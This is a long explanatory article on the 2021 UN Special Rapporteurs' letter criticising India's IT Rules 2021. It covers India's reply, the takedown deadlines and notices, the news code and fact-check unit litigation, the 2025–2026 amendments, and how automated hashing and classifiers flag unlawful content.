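# The 2021 letter from UN Special Rapporteurs to India on its Information Technology Rules

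## The letter, the Rules it addressed and India's reply

On 11 June 2021 three United Nations Special Rapporteurs, who are independent experts, wrote to the government of India about its new rules for online platforms, digital news and video streaming. They were Irene Khan (freedom of expression), Clément Voule (freedom of assembly and association) and Joseph Cannataci (privacy). Their eight-page letter, numbered OL IND 8/2021, concerned the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules 2021), which India had notified, or formally published as law, on 25 February. The experts wrote that the Rules did not appear to meet the standards on privacy and free expression in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty that India joined in 1979. India rejected the criticism in a reply it made public on 20 June.

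According to Law Times Journal's *Provisions of Indian New IT Rules Do Not Appear To Meet Requirements*, the experts welcomed the aim of making social media companies more accountable but encouraged the government to withdraw, review or reconsider certain key parts of the Rules. Alawadhi (2021), in *UN's special rapporteurs ask govt to review new IT rules*, reported that they also wanted a detailed review of the Rules as a whole, in consultation with everyone affected, including civil society groups that work on privacy and digital rights. Quotations from the letter here follow the long passages that Indian outlets reprinted.

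Most of the criticism concerned three duties. Platforms had to remove content when a court or an official ordered it, on grounds the experts thought too vague and within deadlines they thought too short. The largest platforms came under pressure to use automated tools to search for unlawful posts. Large messaging services had to be able to identify who first sent a given message, which is hard to reconcile with end-to-end encryption because it allows only the sender and recipient to read a message.

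The experts wrote during the pandemic and large protests by farmers. According to The Wire, an Indian news site that had gone to court against the Rules, the experts cited an instruction from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) to Twitter to shut down more than 1,000 accounts during those protests. That instruction came before the Rules, so it is evidence of how officials used the powers they already had. The experts argued that the Rules would give officials more power.

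### What a communication is

A Special Rapporteur is an expert whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints to report on one right or one country. Rapporteurs are unpaid and are not UN staff (UN News, 2026). To raise a matter with a government, they send a formal letter, called a communication, through the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The Geneva-based International Service for Human Rights, or ISHR (2025), notes in its handbook that many of these letters start with information from campaigners or victims. Some letters concern past or ongoing violations. Others concern bills, laws and policies, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty's *Submission of information to the special procedures*. The letter to India has "OL" in its number, which stands for "other letter", the label for this last kind.

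Letters about legislation become public after 48 hours and most others after 60 days, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025). So the Indian press had the experts' letter quickly, and India's reply at almost the same time.

Communications are not legally binding. Special Rapporteurs can use them to ask a government for an explanation or a change, but they cannot annul a rule, fine the government or compel it to reply. In 2024 the UN Human Rights Council's experts sent 665 communications to 124 states and 145 other recipients, and the Council put the rate of substantive replies at about 47 per cent. India replied to the 2021 letter within nine days.

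LawBeat's *IT Rules, 2021* found several similar letters to other countries, including earlier ones to Germany, France and Italy. The two most recent dated from 2020, when Khan's predecessor David Kaye held the expression mandate. One, sent in March, concerned the EARN IT bill in the United States, which aimed to curb child sexual abuse material online. The bill would have made platforms earn their legal immunity by following "best practices" from a 19-member commission drawn largely from law enforcement. The letter warned that such a commission might weaken encryption, and that liability for "recklessness", rather than actual knowledge, would push companies to delete lawful posts.

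Brazil received a letter in July 2020 about a bill against deliberate disinformation. The objections were to compulsory identification of users, a duty to store messages for three months, liability for third-party posts, and the little time left for debate and consultation. Nearly all of these objections reappear in the letter to India. Unlike the American and Brazilian bills, the IT Rules 2021 were already in force when the letter was sent. LawBeat also found a reply from India on the UN website, but none from the United States or Brazil.

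### How the Rules work

The IT Rules 2021 are subordinate legislation, meaning law that ministers write under a power Parliament has given them, here in section 87(2) of the Information Technology Act 2000. Business Insider India's *A UN report says India's new IT rules do not conform* (2021) quotes the experts as saying that the Rules were "not subject to parliamentary review or opened for consultation". The claim about parliamentary review is slightly overstated, because section 87(3) of the Act requires the government to lay its rules before both Houses, which may amend or annul them. But the rules apply in the meantime, and they don't need a vote or a debate first.

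Most of the Rules concern intermediaries, the legal term for services that carry or host what other people post, such as social networks, messaging apps and internet providers. India summarised the duties in an annex to its reply, which appears in full in Ten News' *Permanent Commission of India responds to the concerns raised*. Every intermediary must appoint a grievance officer, who acknowledges a complaint within 24 hours and resolves it within 15 days. The intermediary must also take down nude, sexual or impersonating images of a person within 24 hours of a complaint, and remove unlawful material when a court or an authorised agency tells it to.

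A "significant social media intermediary", a social media service with more users than a threshold set by the government, has several additional duties. It must employ three people resident in India: a chief compliance officer, a contact available to law enforcement at all hours, and a grievance officer. It must also have a physical address there and publish monthly reports on complaints and removals. When it removes a post on its own initiative, it must tell the user why and give them a chance to dispute the decision. The duty to identify a message's first sender applies only to messaging services of this size.

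India presented the threshold as a way of sparing small firms, but rule 6 lets the government extend the heavier duties to other intermediaries. The Wire reported that the experts objected to this as an "unfettered discretion" in the hands of officials.

A company that breaches any of these duties can lose its safe harbour under Section 79 of the 2000 Act, which protects an intermediary from liability for its users' posts so long as it exercises due diligence as the Rules define it. A company that misses a deadline or leaves a required position unfilled therefore risks not only a penalty for that lapse but also suits or prosecution over what its users wrote. The experts' main prediction was that platforms would delete too much, because deleting a lawful post carries very little risk while keeping an unlawful one could expose them to serious liability.

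A separate part of the Rules, which the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting administers, covers online news publishers and streaming services. Streaming services must rate their programmes in five age categories and put parental locks on those rated 13+ or higher. News publishers must follow the Press Council of India's norms of journalistic conduct and the programme code for cable television. A complaint goes first to the publisher, then to a self-regulatory body headed by a retired judge or other eminent person, and finally to an inter-departmental government committee.

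That committee troubled the experts. They wrote that oversight of the media should lie with an autonomous body, "independent from any pressure, especially political pressure", as quoted in Maktoob Media's *India's IT rules compromise right to privacy of every internet user*. India replied that the code put online news on a level with print and television. The comparison does not hold for print, at least, because, as The Wire pointed out, the Press Council Act of 1978 provides for the regulation of newspapers without government interference, while the new code places government officials at the top.

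### The standard the experts applied

Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. Its third paragraph lets a state limit that freedom only on conditions that lawyers call the three-part test:

- The limit must rest on a law, and the law must be clear enough for people to know in advance what it forbids.
- It must serve an aim on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
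- It must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, so that a harsh measure fails where a milder one would do.

A restriction must pass all three tests. The experts raised few objections to India's aims, since preventing incitement or child abuse is clearly a legitimate reason to restrict speech. Their objections were mainly about clarity and proportionality. One of their examples was the ban on "racially or ethnically objectionable" content, which leaves users and platforms unsure what is prohibited.

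Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy and correspondence. It does not list legitimate aims for interference, but UN bodies apply much the same tests to it. In its *Concluding observations on the fourth periodic report of India* (2024), the UN Human Rights Committee, the panel of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, asked India to bring its laws on surveillance, content and data into line with Article 17 and with "legality, proportionality and necessity". The rapporteurs complained under this article that officials could order access to user data without a check by a judge. A month before their letter, *India's IT Rules, 2021* (2021), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, had applied the same two articles and found that the Rules breached both.

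India accepts this standard with a qualification. When it joined the Covenant, it declared that it would apply Article 19(3) in conformity with Article 19 of its Constitution, which allows "reasonable restrictions" on speech for a list of purposes. The Supreme Court gives effect to the Covenant, but domestic law prevails where the two conflict, as the UN Human Rights Committee noted with regret. India has also not joined the Covenant's Optional Protocols, one of which lets individuals complain to the Committee, so an Indian user whose post is removed under the Rules must seek a remedy in the Indian courts.

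### India's case

The Rules took effect for the large platforms on 26 May 2021. WhatsApp challenged the tracing duty in court, and on 27 May the government issued a detailed press release defending the Rules. The experts' letter followed two weeks later. India's Permanent Mission in Geneva sent the reply, and the government's press office released the text on 20 June, as PIB's *India's Information Technology Rules, 2021* (2021) records. The reply consists of a short diplomatic note, a longer information note and the annex.

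India first argued that the Rules were needed, citing widespread concern about the use of social media to recruit terrorists, circulate obscene content, commit fraud and incite violence. It said that the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha, had repeatedly asked for platforms to be held accountable under Indian law. India also wrote that the Supreme Court had directed the government, in *Prajwala* (2018) and *Facebook v. Union of India* (2019), to frame guidelines against child pornography and related content. In the second case, it added, the Court had called for a regime to find the originators of such messages.

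By India's own account, both directions dealt with child pornography and related material. Those cases therefore give good reason for removing such images quickly and for having some means of finding who first circulated them, but they do not justify a code on news publishing or removal orders unrelated to sexual abuse.

India based the rest of its general defence on its institutions. It wrote that the Constitution guarantees free speech and that an independent judiciary and "a robust media" are part of its democratic structure, so worries about expression were "highly misplaced". On privacy it cited *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right, and said it had framed the Rules with reasonableness and proportionality in mind. It did not show how any particular rule meets those principles, and it did not mention the Covenant in either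 note, although the experts had built their whole case on it. Independent courts can strike down a bad rule once somebody challenges it, but that leaves open whether the rule was clear and proportionate to begin with. The American organisation Freedom House took a less favourable view of India's record, rating the country's internet "Partly Free" in *Freedom on the Net 2021* and recording a fourth straight year of decline.

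India did answer two specific concerns. It described the tracing duty as narrow, for use when other means had failed. It called the fear that people might flood platforms with malicious complaints "misplaced, exaggerated and disingenuous". The Wire observed that India did not explain what would happen if too many complaints came in.

India's reply wrongly told the UN that before the new Rules users "had no opportunity to file a complaint" about abuse of social media. Rule 3(11) of India's 2011 Rules already required every intermediary to name a grievance officer, who had one month to deal with complaints. The 2021 Rules shortened that deadline and strengthened the requirement.

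### Did India consult?

The experts wrote that the government had not opened the Rules for consultation. But India replied that MeitY and the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting "undertook broad consultations in 2018", invited public comments on a draft, and settled the final text after an inter-ministerial meeting.

The government consulted the public on some parts of the Rules but not others. MeitY published a draft on 24 December 2018 and took public comments into 2019. The draft amended the 2011 Rules and dealt only with intermediaries. It included a tracing duty, a duty to find and remove unlawful content with automated tools, and a 24-hour deadline for obeying removal orders, which the final Rules relaxed to 36 hours. Companies and campaigners had therefore been able to comment on the three duties that the experts criticised most, and the letter was mistaken on this point.

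The experts were right about news and streaming. The 2018 draft had no ethics code, three-level complaints system or government committee. The government placed online news and streaming under the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting only in November 2020, so that ministry probably had nothing to consult on two years earlier. The draft also lacked the chief compliance officer and the monthly reports, and the government never published the combined text of February 2021 for comment.

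The Wire had tried to find out what consultation took place by requesting the drafting records under the Right to Information Act, India's freedom of information law. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting refused most of the request and listed only two seminars and one meeting. Two of the three concerned streaming, and none concerned digital news. The Wire was a party to litigation over the Rules, and the response to its request does not show how MeitY handled the 2018 draft. Still, if the ministry had a fuller record of consultation, it would have had good reason to produce it.

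The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, made the same complaint about a later amendment to the Rules. In a March 2023 update, it called for the amendment's repeal and for "broader, more transparent public consultation" before any further regulation of content.

### What UN bodies said afterwards

On 1 July 2021, less than three weeks after the letter, Khan appeared before the Human Rights Council, where India could respond to her in person. Its delegate cited constitutional guarantees and Supreme Court judgments that had widened free speech, but he did not mention the Rules (Permanent Mission of India, *Statement by India under Agenda Item 3*, 2021). Four years later, another Indian delegate also began with the Constitution (Permanent Mission of India, *Statement by India under Agenda Item 3*, 2025).

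The most authoritative UN comment since then is the Human Rights Committee's review of July 2024, its first of India since 1997. The Committee did not name the IT Rules, so its findings are not a judgment on them, but it criticised the blocking of online content "on vaguely defined grounds and without court authorization", which is very close to what the three rapporteurs had written. It also found that India's legislation on content and data lacked adequate privacy safeguards, and recommended judicial review and independent oversight. The Committee asked India to report back by July 2027 on corruption, discrimination and counter-terrorism. India does not have to report on online expression and privacy until its next full report, due about 2031, which will be followed by a dialogue in Geneva in 2032.

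Khan returned to the subject in general terms in June 2026, with a report on the power of governments and technology companies over speech. She repeated that restrictions must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* (2026). The Geneva International Centre for Justice (GICJ, 2026), a non-governmental organisation, records no exchange about the IT Rules in its account of the Council's debate on 17 June. It does record that India's delegation complained of "persistent biases and inconsistencies" in some of the report's findings and said that states need regulatory tools against cybercrime, child exploitation and disinformation.

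## Orders to remove content: broad grounds and short deadlines

Under rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules 2021, an Indian official who wanted Facebook to remove a user's post needed either a court order or a notice under section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, sent by an agency that the central or a state government had authorised. Either way, the post had to break some law. The grounds included public order, defamation, decency and the security of the state, as well as anything else "prohibited under any law". The 2021 text set no minimum rank for the official issuing the notice, did not require reasons, and did not oblige anyone to tell the user.

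Facebook then had 36 hours to take the post down. A separate 24-hour limit for intimate images starts when the person shown, or someone acting for them, complains to the platform, without any official being involved. This shorter limit is easier to defend because a moderator can usually recognise an intimate image on sight, whereas deciding whether a post threatens public order takes some legal judgment.

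If Facebook refused to remove the post, it would lose safe harbour under rule 7 and could be punished under whatever law the post had broken. Rule 4(1)(a) also makes the chief compliance officer of a large platform personally liable in such proceedings if that officer failed to ensure due diligence, though only after a hearing. The Rules themselves do not set a prison term for ignoring a notice, so any prison sentence would come from another law. A company that keeps a lawful post online should win in the end, but its compliance officer risks prison if a court finds the post unlawful.

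Section 69A of the same Act gives the central government a stronger power to order content blocked, but on fewer grounds, chiefly national security and public order. Disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The procedure is also stricter, and Human Rights Watch (2026) lists its main safeguards as written reasons, a senior official's signature, a review committee, and a chance for the user to respond if the authorities can identify them. However, the orders are confidential, and in an emergency the government can block content first and hold the hearing later.

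### The experts' argument

In passages of their letter that Countercurrents reprinted, the three rapporteurs first objected that terms such as "patently false and untrue", "harmful to child" and "threatens the unity… of India" were too broad and too poorly defined to guide anyone's conduct. They added that human rights law protects even false statements. The Human Rights Committee's guidance on Article 19 does not allow a general ban on mistaken opinions, and a joint declaration by international free-speech experts calls for the abolition of vague bans on "false news".

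These terms come from rule 3(1)(b), which lists what a platform must tell its users not to post, and not from the rule on removal orders, rule 3(1)(d). An official who sends a notice under rule 3(1)(d) must rely on a prohibition in an actual law. The clause on false content is also narrower than the quoted words suggest, because it requires an intent to mislead or harass someone for financial gain, or to cause injury.

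The objection still applies in a different form, because users can complain about anything on the list and the platform must then decide what "racially or ethnically objectionable" means. In October 2022 the government went further and required platforms to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting such material. The grounds for official notices are also broad, since "any law" covers a very large number of central and state statutes.

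The experts also feared that short deadlines and criminal penalties "could lead service providers to remove legitimate expression as a precaution", as The Wire quoted them. There was already some evidence of this in India. In 2011 Rishabh Dara, a researcher working with the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, sent deliberately flawed removal notices to seven prominent intermediaries, and six removed more than they had to. The sample was small, and Dara posed as an ordinary complainant under the older 2011 Rules, so the test does not measure how companies treat government notices. But if companies complied with flawed notices from a stranger, they are unlikely to resist the police more firmly.

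Finally, the experts objected to removals without an order from a court or an independent administrative authority. According to an earlier UN report they quoted, such orders should come from "an independent and impartial judicial authority". They also cited the Supreme Court's leading judgment on online speech, *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015).

*Shreya Singhal* gives little support to the experts' demand for an independent authority, which rests on international standards rather than Indian case law. The Court held that a platform loses its protection only if it ignores a court order or a government notification. The letter described the judgment as accepting a reasoned order from a "judicial, administrative, or government body". This protects platforms against private complainants, but it still allows officials to act without a judge.

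The same judgment supports a better argument. The Court said that official notices must stay within Article 19(2) of the Constitution, which lists the permitted reasons for restricting speech. Rule 3(1)(d) repeats that list but goes beyond it by adding "any law".

### Twitter and the farmers' protests

The experts cited MeitY's direction to Twitter to shut down accounts as an example of how officials might use the Rules. According to Countercurrents, the ministry gave the direction on the ground that the accounts were spreading misinformation about the protests.

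The ministry issued that direction under section 69A, so it is not evidence of how notices under rule 3(1)(d) work. It is still relevant to the experts' wider worry that officials would use removal powers against journalists and critics. Section 69A does not list misinformation as a ground, so the ministry had to treat it as a threat to public order or security. If the ministry could do that under section 69A, rule 3(1)(d) deserved at least as much suspicion because it has fewer safeguards.

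The experts were also troubled by the blocking of digital news. They considered blocking a whole news site an extreme measure that often cuts off "perfectly legitimate content" along with the offending article. Rule 16 lets the top civil servant at the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting block online news in an emergency without first hearing the publisher. A committee of officials then reviews the decision within 48 hours. In 2021 the ministry defended the rule by saying that MeitY's top civil servant had held the same power since 2009. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that officials review other officials' decisions.

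### India's answer

In its reply, as Ten News published it, India presented the Rules as giving ordinary users somewhere to take their grievances if they suffered abuse online. That is a good answer to a question about intimate images, but it does little to address government notices, where the state is the complainant and the user may need redress.

India responded most sharply to the concern that people would flood platforms with malicious complaints. It called this concern "disingenuous" and said it showed an unwillingness to deal with users' grievances "while using their data to earn revenues". The latter criticism applies to technology companies, not to the UN experts.

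The reply did not define any of the disputed terms or explain why 36 hours was long enough. It also did not address the liability of employees, the lack of an independent check, the blocking of news sites or the order to Twitter. The rules give users the right to dispute a removal only when a large platform acts on its own initiative, not when an official requests it. Five years later, this gap was at the centre of the dispute.

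### The news code and the fact-check unit

Indian courts considered the experts' concern about the press within weeks. In August 2021 the Bombay High Court suspended the three-level complaints system and online news publishers' duty to follow the code of ethics. The Madras High Court took the same view in September and warned that government oversight "may rob the media of its independence". Both decisions were interim stays. The Bombay court did not suspend the emergency blocking power in rule 16, partly because the government already had a similar power under the older blocking rules.

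In April 2023, the government amended the rules to provide for its own fact-check unit, which could label online content about the central government's business as fake, false or misleading. A platform that left labelled content up risked losing its safe harbour. The government argued that the public has a right to accurate information about what the state is doing, and that it knows its own business best. It also said that platforms could add a disclaimer instead of deleting the post.

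The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media groups challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court. The two judges who heard the case disagreed with each other in January 2024. The government set up the unit in March, and the Supreme Court suspended it a day later. In September a third judge sided with the challengers, and the High Court struck the amendment down. The third judge's reasons included the vagueness of "fake, false or misleading" and the chilling effect of threatening platforms' safe harbour. The rapporteurs had made both points about the original Rules in 2021.

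### Sahyog

The government did better in court with Sahyog (Hindi for "cooperation"), an online portal through which central agencies and state police send section 79(3)(b) notices to platforms. The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre set it up, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). The government's justification is that many agencies deal with fraud, abuse and incitement online, and a single channel lets them reach many companies quickly.

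X, formerly Twitter, refused to join the portal and sued in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that section 79 only describes when a platform loses its immunity and doesn't give officials power to order removals, so the portal let them avoid the safeguards of section 69A. The court dismissed the case in September 2025. It held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens, and that *Shreya Singhal* concerned the 2011 Rules and did not govern the new ones. X said it would appeal. The holding on *Shreya Singhal* matters more for users because it weakens the main precedent that limits official notices.

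Four weeks later the government tightened the procedure. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), in force since 15 November 2025, require a notice to give its legal basis, describe the unlawful act and identify the exact web address. The issuing officer must normally hold at least the rank of joint secretary, or deputy inspector general in the police. A more senior official must review all notices once a month to check that they are "necessary, proportionate" and within the law.

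These changes improve the Rules and add two words from the rapporteurs' test. But the reviewer belongs to the same government that sent the notice and may not review it until weeks after the post has been removed. Human Rights Watch reads the amendment as formalising the Sahyog portal, although the text does not name it. Human Rights Watch also quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, which predicted that these notices would become "the primary censorship tool" because they are simpler and faster than section 69A orders and involve no hearing.

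### From 36 hours to three

On 10 February 2026 the government cut the time for obeying a court order or official notice from 36 hours to three. The change took effect on 20 February, along with several shorter deadlines for complaints.

| What the platform must do | 2021 Rules | From 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey a court order or official notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on a complaint about intimate or impersonating images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
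| Resolve an ordinary complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour takedown deadline applies to unlawful content of any kind, according to Dawn's *India tightens grip on social media with new 3-hour takedown rule* (2026). News On AIR's *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026), from the state broadcaster, presented it as a measure against deepfakes. The same amendment did introduce duties on AI-generated content. Meta declined to comment on the change.

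Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, reported the official reason for the three-hour deadline, which was that 36 hours is too long once a post has gone viral. This is hard to dispute for a faked video that could start a riot, but it is a poor reason to rush a decision about a cartoon or a year-old news report, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them. In three hours a company can check that a notice is in order and remove the post, but it can hardly find out whether the official was right to order the removal.

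The number of removals has since risen sharply. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, cites Meta's own figures showing that the company restricted 5.44 million items in India between January and June 2026, up from 41,400 in the previous six months and 28,000 in the first half of 2025. The figures do not show how many of these restrictions were mistaken. They also do not isolate the effect of the new deadline, since there were large youth protests in the same months.

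The government says that most takedowns over the past two years targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. The Software Freedom Law Center, India (SFLC.in), a legal group, found that most of the content removed after the protests was political. Both statements could be true, because they describe different sets of posts, but outsiders cannot check while the notices stay secret. Surya and Usmani report that a freedom of information request about Sahyog went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to similar questions put to the Delhi police.

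The issue arose again over protests in October 2026, much as it had in 2021. Opposition parties and a pressure group called for demonstrations in Delhi on 10 October to demand that the Chief Election Commissioner resign over alleged mass deletions from the electoral rolls. The day before, Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content linked* (2026) reported that MeitY had asked large platforms to act against unlawful posts about the protests, which it feared might disturb public order or incite violence. SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) then documented restrictions on posts about the demonstrations.

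*When the Watchdogs Are Silenced* (York, 2026) reports that in early November X told SFLC.in that the Delhi police had asked for action on 42 web addresses. These included accounts or posts belonging to SFLC.in and the Internet Freedom Foundation, which document such requests, and others that recorded legal notices. The police cited hate speech, defamation of the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS, and safety.

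### The draft second amendment

While platforms were adapting to the three-hour limit, MeitY proposed a second amendment of 2026, which would make safe harbour depend on obeying the ministry's advisories, clarifications, codes of practice and similar documents. The draft would also bring ordinary users who post about news and current affairs under the code for publishers, and let the inter-departmental committee consider content that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting refers to it.

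The government called these changes "clarificatory and procedural". Global Network Initiative's *GNI Raises Concerns Over India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) disputes that description with good reason. Rules must be published in the official gazette and laid before Parliament, but a ministry can quickly write an advisory without either step. Making advisories binding would change who can impose duties on platforms and how quickly. The proposal on users is just as substantial, since courts have suspended the main parts of the publishers' code even for publishers.

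MeitY took comments on the draft in the spring. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that an official said in August that the ministry might bring in the part on advisories separately. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. By then, Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) had reported that the government was also considering amending the Act itself to make platforms liable for content their algorithms promote.

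### Telling the user

A user can't challenge a notice without knowing that it exists. The Facebook page of Haryana 24 News Network, a regional news company, became unavailable in India after a police notice of 21 August 2026, but the police had not sent the company a copy. The police said that one of the company's directors was accused of extortion and had used the page to intimidate the victim.

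On 5 October the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside on two grounds, according to Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*. First, the superintendent who issued it was below the rank that the Rules require, and the court rejected the state's claim that he was using a delegated power. Second, the court held that natural justice requires telling the user, although the Rules do not mention it, so the authorities must send the user a copy when they send the notice to the platform. *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the court ordered the page restored within 24 hours.

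The case shows that the 2025 amendment can protect people, since its rule on rank was enough to defeat the notice. But much depends on the user finding out, because Facebook had acted on a notice that was invalid on its face, as the rapporteurs had predicted companies would. The ruling directly binds authorities only in the court's own territory, though judges elsewhere may follow it.

In late October a senior official said that MeitY was not issuing the takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). But weeks later X told Prashanth Rangaswamy, a film critic in Tamil Nadu, that it had restricted his satirical post at MeitY's request.

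At the start of December, MeitY issued an advisory asking platforms to share government notices with affected users and to state the action taken and the alleged violation. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) adds that the advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, the kind that Twitter received during the farmers' protests. The advisory gives the duty to inform users to the platforms, although the High Court had placed it on the authorities. The advisory is not binding, so a platform that ignores it keeps its safe harbour unless MeitY adopts the draft rule that critics want withdrawn.

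## Automated tools that search for unlawful content

Rule 4(4) of the IT Rules 2021 requires large platforms to look for certain unlawful content before anyone complains about it. The duty is much narrower than in the 2018 draft, which covered all unlawful content. However, the government strengthened the duty in February 2026 and added others for AI-generated content.

### What rule 4(4) requires

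The rule covers social media services with more than five million registered users in India. In the 2021 version, which Indian Kanoon's *Section 4 in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (2021) reproduces, these platforms had to "endeavour to deploy technology-based measures", such as automated tools, to find two kinds of content:

- depictions or simulations of rape or child sexual abuse, "whether explicit or implicit"
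- anything "exactly identical in content" to material the platform had already removed under rule 3(1)(d), the rule on court orders and official notices

If a user tries to open such material, the platform must show a notice saying that it has identified the material as belonging to one of these categories. Rule 4(4) does not itself require the platform to delete anything, although a platform that knowingly leaves child abuse images online would break other laws.

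PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* correctly ties the second category to earlier blocking by a court or the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, described the category too broadly, as content that platforms had previously removed "for violating rules". If Facebook deletes a post only because it breaks Facebook's own standards, copies of that post fall outside the rule.

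The rule also has three safeguards. The tools must be proportionate, taking account of free speech and privacy. People must oversee them and review them periodically. The review must consider the tools' accuracy, fairness, tendency toward bias, and effects on privacy and security.

Kaye's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), written when he held Khan's post, recommended something similar but called for rigorous audits and broad input from users and civil society. The Indian rule leaves the review to the platform, with no outside auditor and no duty to publish the results. Rule 4(9) allows MeitY, but not users, to request more information.

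### Fingerprints and classifiers

Platforms search for unlawful content in two main ways. The first, fingerprint matching, starts with a file that someone has already judged unlawful. Software uses a formula to convert the file into a short string of characters, known as a hash or fingerprint, which the platform adds to a list. When a user uploads a file, the software calculates its fingerprint in the same way and checks it against the list, without having to identify what the file shows. If the fingerprint matches one on the list, the platform can block the upload or send it to a moderator.

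The simplest fingerprints change completely when one pixel changes, so a user can avoid detection by resizing the picture. Perceptual hashes solve this by giving similar fingerprints to pictures that look alike. The platform then has to decide how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also some innocent pictures.

The second method is a classifier, which can assess material that nobody has seen before. Developers train a model on examples that people have labelled as lawful or unlawful. The model scores each new post for how likely it is to be unlawful, and the platform flags everything above a chosen cut-off. If the platform lowers the cut-off, it catches more unlawful posts but also flags more lawful ones.

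The "exactly identical" part of rule 4(4) needs only matching, probably with perceptual hashes, since a video re-saved in another format still has the same content. Matching also works for known images of child abuse, and Kaye noted that companies already used it widely for this purpose in 2018. But a new recording of abuse has no hash on any list, so a classifier or a person has to find it. New simulations and "implicit" depictions also need a classifier or a person, and are harder to identify because it is less clear what counts.

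### Why most flags can be wrong

A tool can classify most posts correctly even when most of the posts it flags are lawful. Suppose, for illustration, that users publish 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are unlawful, and that the tool catches 95% of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. It will miss 500 unlawful posts and flag the other 9,500, but it will also flag 99,900 lawful posts, so only about 9% of its flags will be right.

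The problem is that lawful posts outnumber unlawful ones by almost a thousand to one, so a small error rate among them produces a very large number of errors. With everything else unchanged, the result depends heavily on that rate:

| Lawful posts wrongly flagged | Number of lawful posts flagged | Number of unlawful posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,900 | 9,500 | 9% |
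| 0.1% | 9,990 | 9,500 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 999 | 9,500 | 90% |

If the platform sends every flag to a moderator, these mistakes take up moderators' time, but no lawful post has to be removed. At 30 seconds each, checking the 109,400 daily flags in the first row would take about 910 hours, or 114 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, it deletes almost 100,000 lawful posts a day. Human oversight is therefore a very important safeguard, but the rule doesn't specify how many flags a person must check.

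In exact matching with modern fingerprints, the chance that two different files share a fingerprint is so small that a platform can ignore it, even across billions of uploads. Almost every match is therefore a real copy, however rare the material is. But matching can't find material that isn't already on the list, and a match proves only that the file is listed, not that it is unlawful. If a lawful post is wrongly listed, the software will flag every exact copy of it.

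### Can a machine judge context?

The experts' first objection, in the passage that Alawadhi quoted, was that automated tools are "unlikely to accurately evaluate cultural contexts". They aimed this more at platforms that might automate removals to avoid liability than at rule 4(4).

Context matters very little for photographs of child abuse, which are unlawful whoever posts them, but much more for depictions of rape, because the words "simulation" and "implicit" could cover a scene in a feature film or a survivor's drawing. Kaye listed similar mistakes from around the world, including the removal of evidence of war crimes and of posts that argued against hate groups. He blamed overreliance on automation, but also overworked moderators and a poor grasp of local language and culture.

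Judging copies of removed posts can also require context. Suppose the police order Facebook to remove a video for incitement. A fact-checker might repost the same video to counter the incitement by showing that it was staged. Rule 4(4) also does not require a platform to take content off its matching list when a court finds the original notice invalid, as one did in the Haryana 24 News Network case.

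The experts relied on their predecessors' work, and classifiers have improved a great deal since 2018. Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. Newer models can handle much more slang and irony than the keyword filters of a decade ago. But a tool that works well in English or Hindi may do worse in Assamese or Santali, so the objection now has to be tested separately for each language.

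### Is this general monitoring?

The experts' second objection was that the Rules create a "general monitoring obligation". According to The Quint's *Why India's New IT Rules Violate International Human Rights Law*, they expected this to lead to "monitoring and filtering of user-generated content at the point of upload". Platforms would then block posts before publication without due process, and users would have to justify their speech when the state should have to justify restricting it. Kaye had recommended that states avoid laws requiring proactive filtering, which he considered incompatible with privacy and likely to amount to pre-publication censorship.

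Platforms only have to search for two kinds of content, but they can't find it without checking what everyone posts. With exact matching, the intrusion is fairly small, because the software only checks whether a post is on a list of banned content. The experts' objection is stronger for classifiers, which have to analyse the content of every post. On services with end-to-end encryption, the company can't read the messages on its servers.

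In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's ban on general monitoring does not prevent a court from ordering Facebook to remove identical copies of a post already found illegal. The Indian rule goes further because it can cover copies of a post that an official, but no court, has found unlawful.

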